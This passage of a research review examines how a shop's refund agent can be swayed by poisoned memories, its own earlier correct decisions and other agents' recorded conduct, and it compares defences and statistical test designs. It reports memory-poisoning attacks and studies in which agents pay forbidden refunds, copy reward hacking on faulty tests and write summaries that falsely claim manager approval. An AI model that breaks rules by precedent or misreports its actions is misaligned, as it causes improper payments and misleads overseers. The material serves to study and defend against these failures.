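Memory poisoning also happens outside laboratories. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, on companies that tried to plant favourable text in assistants' memories to influence what the assistants recommend. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. The report is evidence that businesses will attempt such manipulation, but not that anyone has obtained refunds this way.

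Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, cite another incident, reported in June 2026, in which hackers took over Instagram accounts by deceiving Meta's support chatbot. The incident involved account access rather than long-term memory, but it shows that people already try to talk agents into unauthorised account changes.

### What defences achieve and cost

Checking stored text for suspicious content does little to stop attacks that use genuine experiences. Pan and colleagues tried five defences on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the average attack success rate across the five interventions was 58.8%. A keyword filter did not change this rate. A tool that rewrites suspicious memories lowered it by 0.3 percentage points, and a language model acting as a judge lowered it by 1.3. Another defence, which checked whether memories and answers served the current task, lowered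 it by 4.5 points but introduced errors on 1.2% of the questions that the undefended model had answered correctly.

The largest improvement, 8.2 points, came from A-MemGuard, which compares the reasoning that each stored experience suggests and sets aside the outliers. Most of the gain was in the order cases, where the attack success rate fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. In the scope cases, A-MemGuard intervened in 46% of the clean histories but only 18% of the poisoned ones, because the exceptions and boundaries in a clean history make its experiences disagree, while a poisoned history can be consistent throughout. In the shop's log, every large refund ended in payment, so a large refund that was correctly held would be the outlier.

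On Claude Sonnet 5, A-MemGuard reduced the average only from 35.2% to 33.4%. The success rate on forged evidence rose from 19.1% to 30.7%, and A-MemGuard caused errors on 5.2% of questions previously answered correctly. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, was the checker for every defence that needed one, and it had no outside record to check experiences against. A stronger checker with access to the facts would probably do better.

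**Write controls** decide whether a new memory may be stored. Torres and colleagues tested them on office assistants that read email, using five memory systems and four models. Without controls, about 98% of planted falsehoods entered memory and about 60% later changed what the assistant did. A typical falsehood was a notice that a colleague's email address had changed.

Their middle level of control asks a language model to score each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on four properties, then calculates:

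usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The system stores a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. It scores origin as 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0.8 for an internal one, and type as 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact. An instruction from an untrusted sender has a vulnerability of 0.8, so the system rejects it. A false fact from the same sender has a vulnerability of zero. If that fact looks essential for future work, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust, so the system would store it. This may be part of why the middle level still admitted at least 70% of the planted memories with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

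The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist, rejects anything that could cause harm, and has a second model check whether the text manipulated the first. It cut admissions to about 15% with three of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B still admitted 77%. Torres and colleagues then added a screen that rechecks memories when the agent retrieves them. Together, the two reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour from about 60% to below 12%, or to 20% with Llama.

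With most models, the defence made the assistants' answers match the reference answers slightly less closely, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, so it could be weaker against attackers who do.

These controls include **provenance labels**, since the checklist assigns more trust to a user's statement than to a client's email. Srivastava and He propose, but did not test, a stricter version in which the agent cryptographically signs each task it completes and ignores any memory without a valid signature. This should exclude cases that someone else planted, but a valid signature doesn't show that a decision was right. If the agent itself had made the payments in decisions 7, 13, 16 and 19, all four would have valid signatures.

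**Memory repair** tries to weaken bad records after they have entered memory. Liu, Liang and colleagues' system, DREAM, does this by adjusting the weight w in the retrieval score. It adds slight random noise to every stored embedding and measures how well each one keeps its position. DREAM flags records that do much worse than average and lowers their weight over repeated rounds. It raises the weight of stable records that have proved useful. Because DREAM deletes nothing, a wrongly flagged record can recover.

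DREAM works very well against planted records. On a medical-records agent using GPT-5.4 mini, it cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 2.1%, while accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 70.8% to 85.0%. Another attack's success rate fell from 90.7% to 1.6%. DREAM also used fewer tokens than four other defences and took 178 seconds for ten queries, compared with their 214 to 433. On a question-answering agent, it was sensitive to its settings, and accuracy dropped from 61% to 32% when suspect records decayed too aggressively.

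DREAM seems badly suited to the shop's problem, though. It embeds the past request, not the decision, so two refund requests with the same wording would look equally stable even if a manager approved only one. It also favors memories that have been useful, so if the shop counts a completed payment as useful, the repair could strengthen a bad precedent. Liu and colleagues did not test genuine experiences that someone had selected or reordered.

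Training the model can also help. Patlan and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on examples of altered memories in cryptocurrency tasks. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still did its ordinary tasks. By comparison, warnings in the prompt stopped only about 30% of attacks. The training result comes from single-step tasks, so it may not hold for an agent that takes many steps before it pays.

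### Which refund decisions may become examples

Filters and signatures mostly target planted text, so the shop needs a rule that also covers honest mistakes. It can apply the review it already uses for its labelled examples, so that a refund decision becomes reusable only after someone other than the agent confirms it. Until then, the decision stays in the ordinary log, where software can count it when calculating how many refunds to expect, but the agent never sees it as a case to follow.

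| Item | May the agent reuse it? | What the shop stores |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 18, $64 paid, below the limit | Yes, after review | Pay, because the amount is below $200 |
| Decision 11, $245 paid with approval | Yes, after review | Pay, because a manager approved this order |
| Decision 13, $230 paid without approval | Only after correction | Hold, because there was no approval |
| The $250 lamp, if the agent holds it | Yes, after review | Hold, because there was no approval |
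| A customer's statement that a manager agreed | No | Nothing in the examples |
| The agent's own summary of recent practice | No | Nothing in the examples |

Each example should include the fact that decided the case. If decision 11 omitted the approval, it would teach the agent that $245 refunds are acceptable. The shop should store the cases separately and not let the agent condense them into a policy, because the finance department has already written one. Storing them separately removes the effect of their order and leaves no summary that could omit the $200 limit.

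Held requests need the same chance of entering memory as payments, so the review has to cover both. The shop should retire old examples when the rule changes or a reviewer finds a fault. If it kept only the latest ones, a busy week of payments could push out every example of a hold.

The eligibility rule in *MemForm* suggests a simple test, in which the shop runs the same requests with the memory on and off. If the agent holds an unapproved refund without the memory but pays it with the memory, the retrieved cases are the first place to look for the cause.

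If an example turns out to be wrong, deleting it may not be enough, because the agent may have written notes or made decisions while that example was in its context. If the shop has recorded which examples the agent used for each decision, it can also remove any notes that came from the bad example and send the affected refunds back for review.

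## Testing whether the agent's own past decisions sway it

If the shop corrects its examples and removes the bad cases from memory, the agent still reads the decisions it made earlier in the same session. Those decisions can lead it to make an improper payment even if they were all correct. Tian and colleagues designed a test that isolates the effect of a single correct decision, and the shop could run a version of it on its own agent.

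### Two queues that differ by one item

The agent in this test works through ten requests in a row and can carry out each one, skip it or ask the user. In the refund version, the seventh request is above the agent's approval limit and has no manager's approval, so the agent should skip it or ask. Paying it is a violation. In other versions the agent deletes old files or removes unused software packages, and the seventh item is a file under a legal hold or a package that other code still needs.

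The queues come in pairs that differ only in the third item. In the control queue, that item is ordinary, such as a small refund. In the precedent queue, it is a look-alike, which has the same kind of restriction as the seventh item, but someone with the authority to lift the restriction has done so. For example, it might be a large refund that a named manager has approved. The agent should pay that refund, then treat the seventh item exactly as it would in the control queue.

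The precedent effect is the difference between the two violation rates:

precedent effect = violation rate after a look-alike − violation rate after an ordinary item

The effect would be zero for an agent that checked each request's own record, but also for one that was equally careless in both queues. A tester therefore has to look at the two rates as well as the difference.

Tian and colleagues count every precedent episode, even those in which the agent did not release the look-alike. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, released it only 66% of the time. Dropping the episodes without a release would bias the comparison, because an agent that is cautious about the third item may also be cautious about the seventh. Two other language models checked the labels, and both judged that releasing the seventh item broke the rule whichever item had come third. No humans checked the labels.

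### Results for 13 models

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models from nine developers. Anyone can download these models, and each can run on a single graphics processor. In the table, the safe rate is the share of episodes without a violation. Each kind of queue had 192 or 1,536 episodes. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the look-alike had no effect.

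| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate after a look-alike | Drop in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 94.5% | 47.1% | 47.5 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% | 29.2 | 0.0016 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% | 22.9 | 0.0002 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 74.5% | 52.1% | 22.4 | 0.0008 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 99.5% | 85.9% | 13.5 | 0.0002 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.6% | 67.2% | 10.4 | 0.0011 |
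| MiniCPM5-2B | 92.2% | 82.8% | 9.4 | 0.001 |
| granite-4.2-8B | 94.8% | 85.9% | 8.9 | 0.028 |
| Jais-3-7B | 99.6% | 90.9% | 8.7 | 0.0004 |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 99.9% | 94.7% | 5.2 | 0.0001 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0% | 96.2% | 3.8 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 1.1 | 0.0009 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3 | 0.12 |

A good score in the control queue did not guarantee safety. Qwen3.5-9B made one violation in 192 control episodes but 45 in 192 precedent episodes, so a test without look-alikes would have missed almost all of these violations.

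The effects for Gemma-4-E4B and Seed-OSS-36B are not significant at the usual 5% level. When a model has no violations in the control condition, the p-value is 2/2^m, where m is the number of groups of related episodes that contain a violation. Seed-OSS-36B had four violations, so its p-value could not have been below about 12.5%, even if each violation was in a different group. Both effects were significant at the 5% level in repeat runs, although Seed-OSS-36B's was only 0.2 points.

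The table shows each model at whichever of up to three sampling settings gave the largest effect, so it is closer to a worst case than to an average. At the one setting used for all the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B committed no violations in either queue. Nemotron-3.5's figures in the table come from that setting.

The effect also appeared in two new kinds of task, approving timesheets and dispatching maintenance work, but not in a third, sending out contracts. The researchers also ran a test on an existing customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, adding a rule that the agent must not reactivate a suspended phone line after its contract has ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke this rule in 18 of 384 episodes after making an ordinary change to another line, and in 237 of 384 after correctly reactivating another line.

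These models reasoned before acting, which had seemed to solve a related problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total and planted errors in their earlier answers. The more errors a model saw, the more it made, and using a larger model did not help. But Qwen3 models that reasoned first were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A fully correct history was safe in that experiment, but in the phone-line test it led to violations even though the models reasoned first.

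### Larger and commercial models

Tian and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, but their results weakly suggest that such models might do better. Three of the 13 models they tested use more than 25 billion parameters for every word they process, and their safe rates fell by 0.3 to 5.2 points. Four others have about 30 billion or more in total but use only 3 billion per word, and their safe rates fell by 10.4 to 47.5 points. The evidence is weak because these seven models differ in many other ways, and the small Gemma-4-E4B did better than one of the large ones.

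Temkit's study of yes-or-no verdicts tested commercial models, but its tasks had no restriction that someone could lift. Relative to the spread of the results, earlier verdicts affected GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 about half as much as they affected the small GPT-4.1 Nano.

In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models a history of three harmful actions and a choice of what to do next. Four leading Claude and GPT models never chose a harmful action under a neutral prompt, but they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios when the prompt told them to stay consistent with the history. The study tested harmful histories rather than correct past decisions, but the result is still a good reason not to tell a refund agent to be consistent with its past decisions.

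There is also some evidence against a general effect of past decisions. Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide three clear-cut cases and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It got all 768 of the clear-cut cases right. It approved the borderline case 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, with a 95% interval from 26.8 points less to 5.4 points more. They therefore detected no effect, and the estimate was in the opposite direction from copying. However, the earlier cases were not near-copies of the borderline one, and the effect of past decisions depends heavily on how similar the cases are.

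### What the agent carries over

The agent might have committed the violations because it forgot the rule, became more permissive in general, or repeated what it did with the look-alike. Tian and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart by editing the history and running the agent again.

They first took episodes in which the agent had released the look-alike and changed that action to a skip or a question. They left the look-alike itself in the history, along with the notice that lifted its restriction. In all seven models of the main swap test, the agent became more likely to skip the restricted item when the earlier action was changed to a skip, and more likely to ask a question when it was changed to a question.

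Agents do tend to repeat themselves. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that models imitate their own earlier replies as if they were worked examples, and pay more attention to those replies as a conversation gets longer. But this tendency doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because changing the agent's action on an ordinary item changed the skip rate only about a fifth as much.

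The researchers also deleted the look-alike from histories that had ended in a violation. This cut the probability of a violation by 92% for Qwen3.5-4B and 96% for Qwen3.5-9B, after allowing for the effect of deleting an ordinary item. For Nemotron-Cascade-2 and GLM-4.7-Flash, it cut the probability by only 23% to 31%. Those two models often broke the rule in the control queue too, so the precedent probably didn't cause many of their violations.

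Next, they varied the resemblance between the two items. In one set of refund queues, the restricted request was always for $2,400, while the amount of the approved refund before it changed. These are the violation rates, each from 96 episodes:

| Approved refund earlier in the queue | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Nemotron-3.5 | Nemotron-Cascade-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
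| $210 | 14% | 13% | 10% | 1% |
| $800 | 21% | 14% | 17% | 0% |
| $2,150 | 56% | 29% | 58% | 6% |
| $3,000 | 55% | 38% | 67% | 38% |
| $8,000 | 70% | 57% | 40% | 6% |

Violations generally rose as the approved amount approached $2,400, but the models differed above that. The two Nemotron models violated less after an $8,000 refund than after a $3,000 one, as expected if closeness to $2,400 is what matters. The two Qwen models violated most after the $8,000 refund, perhaps because it makes $2,400 seem small. In some models, an approved exception to a different rule had less than half the effect of the look-alike, or even reduced violations, so the agents had not simply become more permissive.

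Adding look-alikes beyond the first made little difference. In two-item queues, one look-alike immediately before the restricted request raised Nemotron-3.5's violation rate from 6% to 54%. Four look-alikes raised it to 63%, and one look-alike eight places earlier raised it to 59%. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rates were 0% with no look-alike, 15% with one and 8% with four. Bigelow and colleagues' formula would predict a steady climb as examples accumulate. Here most of the effect came from the first example, although no test used dozens.

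Writing each item's status beside it, wherever the item appeared, removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. Restating the rule did less in the models where the researchers compared the two. The agents in these tests had to infer the restriction from each item, whereas the shop's agent has its rule in writing. A written rule may not help much, though, if the agent doesn't check whether the order has an approval. Because the status label gives the agent the answer, the result shows where the decision goes wrong but isn't a fair test of a remedy. Retraining the models removed the effect on new cases of the same kinds, and having them judge each release again without the history removed much of it.

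Finally, the researchers asked the agents for a one-word verdict on each item before acting. In four models, most of the extra violations came with the verdict "ALLOWED", so the agents had misjudged the requests rather than knowingly committed violations. In one refund episode, however, Nemotron-3.5 labelled the request a violation, paid it anyway, and wrote in its closing summary that a manager had approved it.

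Such summaries are a problem in themselves. After paying two refunds, only one of which was approved, Qwen3.5-9B reported "2 large refunds over $200 that had manager approval". In the control version of the same queue, it noticed the missing approval and asked what to do.

Together, the edits suggest that the agent reuses its decision on the look-alike instead of checking the restricted item's status. They don't show whether the agent responds to surface features, such as a large amount, or to the same rule covering both items.

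### Why an audit finds no earlier mistake

When an agent fails, investigators usually look for the point at which it first went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise assumes that one early decision introduces the error. In one method from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a language model reads the log one step at a time and stops when it finds a mistake.

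An investigator who applied that method to the refund queue would pass the first six decisions, which are all correct, and stop at the seventh, the improper payment. With no earlier error to explain it, the investigator might reasonably conclude that the agent had made a random slip and change nothing else. If the audit relied on the agent's summary, the investigator might miss the payment altogether, because the summary could wrongly list an approval for the request.

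The shop needs an experiment to find out whether a correct step influenced the agent's later decision. It can copy the history up to the improper payment, replace the approved refund with an ordinary one, and run the agent several times from each version. If the agent pays much less often after the ordinary refund, the precedent contributed. A single rerun isn't enough, because an agent that pays half the time might hold the request by chance.

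### What happens when someone asks again

A customer whose refund the agent holds can simply send the request again. If each attempt has the same independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one improper payment in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each request independently has a 5% chance of leading to a payment, the chance of at least one payment is 40% after ten requests and 51% after 14. At 1% per request, it takes 69 requests for the chance to pass 50%.

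Some requests are much easier to get through than others, so repeated attempts at one request are not independent draws from an average rate. As an extreme case, suppose an agent always pays one of 20 restricted requests and never pays the other 19. Its average rate is 5%, and the chance that a randomly chosen request gets paid stays at 5% however many times the customer tries. In general, putting an average rate into the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of success when a customer retries the same request.

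Qwen3.5-4B's violation rate of 30% in the main precedent test would imply a 97% chance of at least one release in ten independent attempts. When Tian and colleagues sent the same requests ten times, each in a fresh session, they measured 45% on new cases, which was well below that but still far above the 7% they measured without a look-alike. With a look-alike, Nemotron-3.5's chance rose from 18% to 75%, or from 15% to 42% when it reasoned first. Even Qwen3.8-27B's chance rose from 3% to 13% at its most variable sampling setting.

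The 97% figure would apply to ten different customers making one request each, if each request is drawn independently from the same mix, because the average rate is then the right one to put into the formula. The shop should therefore measure retries directly and keep them separate from its estimate of how many improper payments to expect across all customers.

These retries can all happen without an attack. A customer may write again because nobody replied, or software may resend a request after a timeout. If each attempt starts a new session and the agent can't see that it held the request an hour ago, its earlier caution gives no protection.

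### A test for the refund agent

The shop can adapt the paired test to its own rule:

| Position in the queue | Control queue | Precedent queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Ordinary refunds under $200 | The same |
| 3 | $64, changed mind | $245, arrived broken, manager approved this order |
| 4 to 6 | Ordinary refunds under $200 | The same |
| 7 | $250 lamp, arrived broken, no approval | The same |
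| 8 to 10 | Ordinary refunds under $200 | The same |

The two amounts, $245 and $250, are close because a less similar precedent might hide the effect. The shop should vary the products, amounts and wording between pairs of queues, but change only the third item within a pair. Both queues should start from the same clean log, because the agent also reads the last twenty decisions. The agent should run with the prompt, tools and reasoning settings it will have in service, because Tian and colleagues found that the size of the effect varied with the mode.

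The shop should count how often the agent improperly pays the seventh request and how often it holds the approved $245 refund. An agent that refuses every request above $200 would do well on the first measure but deny honest customers valid refunds.

Suppose the agent makes 2 improper payments in 200 control episodes and 14 in 200 precedent episodes. The rates are 1% and 7%, so the precedent effect is 6 percentage points. If the agent sees two unapproved large requests a day, each after an approved one, it would make about one improper payment a week at the 7% rate, compared with about one every seven weeks at 1%.

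The 6 points are an estimate from a limited number of episodes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard method for putting an interval around such a difference. The standard error of each rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a difference between two rates, one squares the standard errors, adds them and takes the square root:

√(0.01 × 0.99/200 + 0.07 × 0.93/200) = 0.0194

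The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (3.8 points), or about 2 to 10 points. Two violations are very few for this approximation, but an interval designed for small counts is almost the same, at 2.2 to 10.5 points. Both intervals exclude zero, so the precedent probably affects the agent.

Miller also recommends comparing matched questions directly, which the shop can do because every control queue has a precedent twin. The shop scores each result 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, subtracts the control score from the precedent score in each pair, and calculates the standard error of those differences. If the twins of both control violations also ended in violations, the interval narrows slightly, to between 2.7 and 9.3 points. If neither twin did, it stays at about 2 to 10 points.

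Finding no violations in 200 episodes can't rule out a small effect. An agent with Qwen3.8-27B's violation rate of 1.1% after a precedent would have about an 11% chance of producing that result.

### Why similar episodes widen the interval

The calculation assumes 200 independent episodes in each arm. A shop might instead reach 200 by writing 25 requests and running each one eight times. If the agent always pays for one lamp and always holds another, repeating those requests adds almost no information, and eight violations on one lamp could amount to only one independent observation.

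*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of episodes in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes they are worth. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect. For 25 requests run eight times each, with 2 and 14 violations as before:

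| Correlation within a request | Design effect | Independent episodes per arm | 95% interval for the precedent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 2.2 to 9.8 points |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 118 | 1.1 to 10.9 points |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 65 | −0.7 to 12.7 points |
| 0.59 | 5.1 | 39 | −2.6 to 14.6 points |

With a correlation of 0.3, the interval includes zero, so the same counts no longer show that the precedent mattered. Higher correlations are realistic. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated runs of the same coding problems. The table treats the two arms as separate samples, so a paired analysis may be more precise. That depends on how similar the differences between twins are within a request.

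Qwen3.5-4B made 2 violations in 192 control episodes and 58 in 192 precedent episodes. These episodes came from 24 groups of related cases. Treating them as independent would give an interval of about 23 to 36 points for the precedent effect. Tian and colleagues, who allowed for the groups, report 14 to 46 points, about two and a half times as wide. The effect is still clearly above zero, but its size is much less certain than it would be if the episodes were independent.

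The shop can account for groups by resampling whole requests, each with all its repeats, instead of single episodes. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller approach, which models the difficulty of each item explicitly, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. But no calculation can make up for having very few requests. Even the corrected standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026).

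For the same number of runs, the shop would learn more from 200 different pairs of queues than from 25 pairs run eight times. The pairs also need to differ in substance, because 200 copies of the broken-lamp request with new order numbers could add little to what the shop would learn from one.

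## Testing whether other people's recorded conduct sways it

Most of what a refund agent reads is about other people. Clerks made many of the decisions in the log, other agents may have made some, and customers chose what to ask for. An agent can learn from the log what people usually do, but it can learn what they get punished for only if the log also shows how somebody responded. With or without those responses, customers' conduct is a poor guide to the shop's rules. If fifty customers claim refunds without a receipt, their claims show that people want such refunds, but not whether the shop allows them.

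Recent experiments suggest that models readily copy conduct they find in a log but are bad at working out the rule behind it.

### A game with scripted histories

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between two others, one from each group, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave a member of its own group minus the points it gave a member of the other.

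The results changed a great deal when agents could keep points. Earlier studies had found that a group name alone made models favour their own side, but those models lost nothing by giving. Chen found the same when agents lost no points by giving, with a median effect of about 6 points in the twelve models that showed it clearly. The effect fell to about 2 points when agents had to give up their own points. Most of the remaining favouritism came from the history, which added roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested.

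Chen replaced the live rounds with scripted ones to find out what in the history mattered. The table shows the resulting favouritism for some of the models, in points out of ten. The agents saw the candidates' names but not their groups when making these decisions.

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Individuals contradicted their group's pattern |
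|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

After an even-handed history, favouritism was at most 1.6 points in all fifteen OpenAI models. After a history in which the agent's own group favoured the other group, all fifteen models favoured the other group too. These models showed no fixed preference for their own group and mostly copied what it had done. Chen repeated the test on three Claude models, and two of them behaved the same way. The third, Claude Opus 5.5, copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

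In live play, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, whatever its history. But the Astra agents had opened every game with even splits, so the history they later read was even too. Given a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points, a bias that live play alone would have missed. The bias was 0.2 points when the script contained only Astra's own past decisions and 5.0 when it contained only other agents' decisions. Similarly, a refund agent that has spent months in a careful shop could look immune to bad examples simply because it has never read any.

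The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Chen ran eight societies per condition, and rewording the prompt often changed the effect of live histories by a couple of points. In GPT-4.1 mini, a plain-prose version of the prompt eliminated that effect. Chen makes the strong claim about history only for the nine stronger models.

### Recognising a person or a group

When Chen hid the group labels, favouritism persisted. The agents could still match each candidate's name to the log, so this result did not establish the lasting bias that earlier research had inferred from it. Chen then also gave the candidates new names, leaving the log unchanged, and favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. With the labels visible, new names made almost no difference in 11 models and a difference of at most 1.4 points in the rest. An agent can therefore connect a new case to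 past conduct using only a person's name or only a group's label.

A group's general conduct can also conflict with how individuals have treated the agent. In the last column of the table, each group generally favoured itself, but one member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards the agent and one outsider had been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured the stingy member of their own group. When Chen displayed the group labels again, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to slightly favouring their own group.

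Chen interprets these results as conformity to a group's conduct, which an individual's own record can override. Some of the effect may be repayment. An agent whose own group favoured the other side also received little from its group, so it had a reason to give little back. But repayment can't be the whole explanation, because after live histories most models also favoured newcomers who carried their group's label and had never given them anything.

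For a refund agent, the individual might be a customer with twelve honest returns. A strong model may well give that record a lot of weight. It should do so when judging whether the lamp really arrived broken, but it should not treat the record as a manager's approval.

### Learning a rule by watching

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models could discover a rule they had not been told. A newcomer entered a simulated café where everyone had to obey one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. Anyone who broke the rule received a red cross that everyone else could see. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the rule and then had to complete new tasks without breaking it.

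In the café, Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of test episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was finding the rule.

At each step, the newcomer also had to write down what it thought the rule was. These beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It then saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without any penalty, and gave up the idea only after it was penalized itself.

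Ignoring 173 moves that contradicted the belief was unjustified, even though a compliant move fits many possible rules and it is therefore reasonable to learn less from one than from a penalty. The set-up may have exaggerated the difference somewhat, since the prompt gave the newcomer's own penalties in words as well as in the picture.

Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. This raised its success on unfamiliar rules from zero to 13.7%, but its beliefs still barely changed after it observed other agents.

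### How an agent can copy without learning

Chen's agents followed other agents' conduct closely and the newcomers in NormGym seemed to ignore it, but these results are compatible because the two tasks require different things. The log in Chen's game contained the exact behaviour to repeat, and no way of splitting the points was wrong, so copying could not fail. In NormGym, the newcomer had to work out which of many regularities the community enforced. If everyone leaves by the left door, for example, there may be a rule about doors, or the left door may just be the nearest.

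The refund agent faces the same ambiguity. Suppose it reads a log in which clerks held every large refund that lacked approval. It may copy the holds without learning that the clerks held those refunds because approval was missing, and then hold a $245 refund that a manager has approved. If it reads a log in which careless clerks paid large refunds without approval, the same copying leads it to pay them too.

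Better learners are not necessarily more selective about what they copy. In the debates that Wynn and colleagues staged, the newcomers that followed the enforced rule best also copied the most unenforced habits. NormGym offers mixed evidence. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules the model had already mastered, after giving all the other agents an additional, harmless habit. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight, so it was not merely imitating. However, 43% of the rules that Claude Opus 5 listed in its final beliefs had no basis in the true rule or the instructions.

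Since conduct alone can't show what an agent has learned, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, also questioned their agents. The agents repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a shared pot, and after each round they privately reported what others typically contributed and what one ought to contribute. They came to agree more closely about what others typically contributed than about what one ought to contribute. The models were small and old, but in all four model families, asking these questions raised contributions by about 0.6 to 1.4 points out of 10, so a tester who asks similar questions may change the conduct being measured.

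Agents don't always conform, either. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, told three open-weight models what share of a community thought it good to cooperate. In a game where a player gains by letting the other do the work, the models generally cooperated less as that share rose. They did the opposite when the prompt mentioned a wish to conform. A line about following colleagues' practice in a refund agent's instructions could have a similar effect, so it needs testing along with the log.

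### From games to transactions

Unlike Chen's agents, a refund agent has a written rule. Vaid (2026) tested agents that also had one in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating on the tests and allowed them to stop and report a fault. Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' work.

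A single accepted violation in that record raised the share of agents that broke the rule from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted violation. A written rule therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, at least for some models. Vaid warns against generalising about developers, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied violations far more often than GPT-5.5.

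Punishing the violation only partly deterred agents from copying it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that copied the violation fell from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every violation, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record broke the rule, compared with 7% when working alone.

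Vaid thinks acceptance works as a kind of permission, and agents often gave it as their reason for copying. But the record also showed them how to commit the violation, since it contained working code that passed the faulty test. This could explain why rejected violations spread too. A refund agent doesn't need a record to learn how to pay, so a visible sanction might deter it more than it deterred the coding agents.

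The test closest to a shop's transactions had similar results. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models recommend a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and suppliers with the relevant certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. They then added a remark about a similar purchase by another office. When that office had been fined, compliance rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. When it had used an uncertified supplier and escaped an audit, compliance fell significantly in only two models, by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok.

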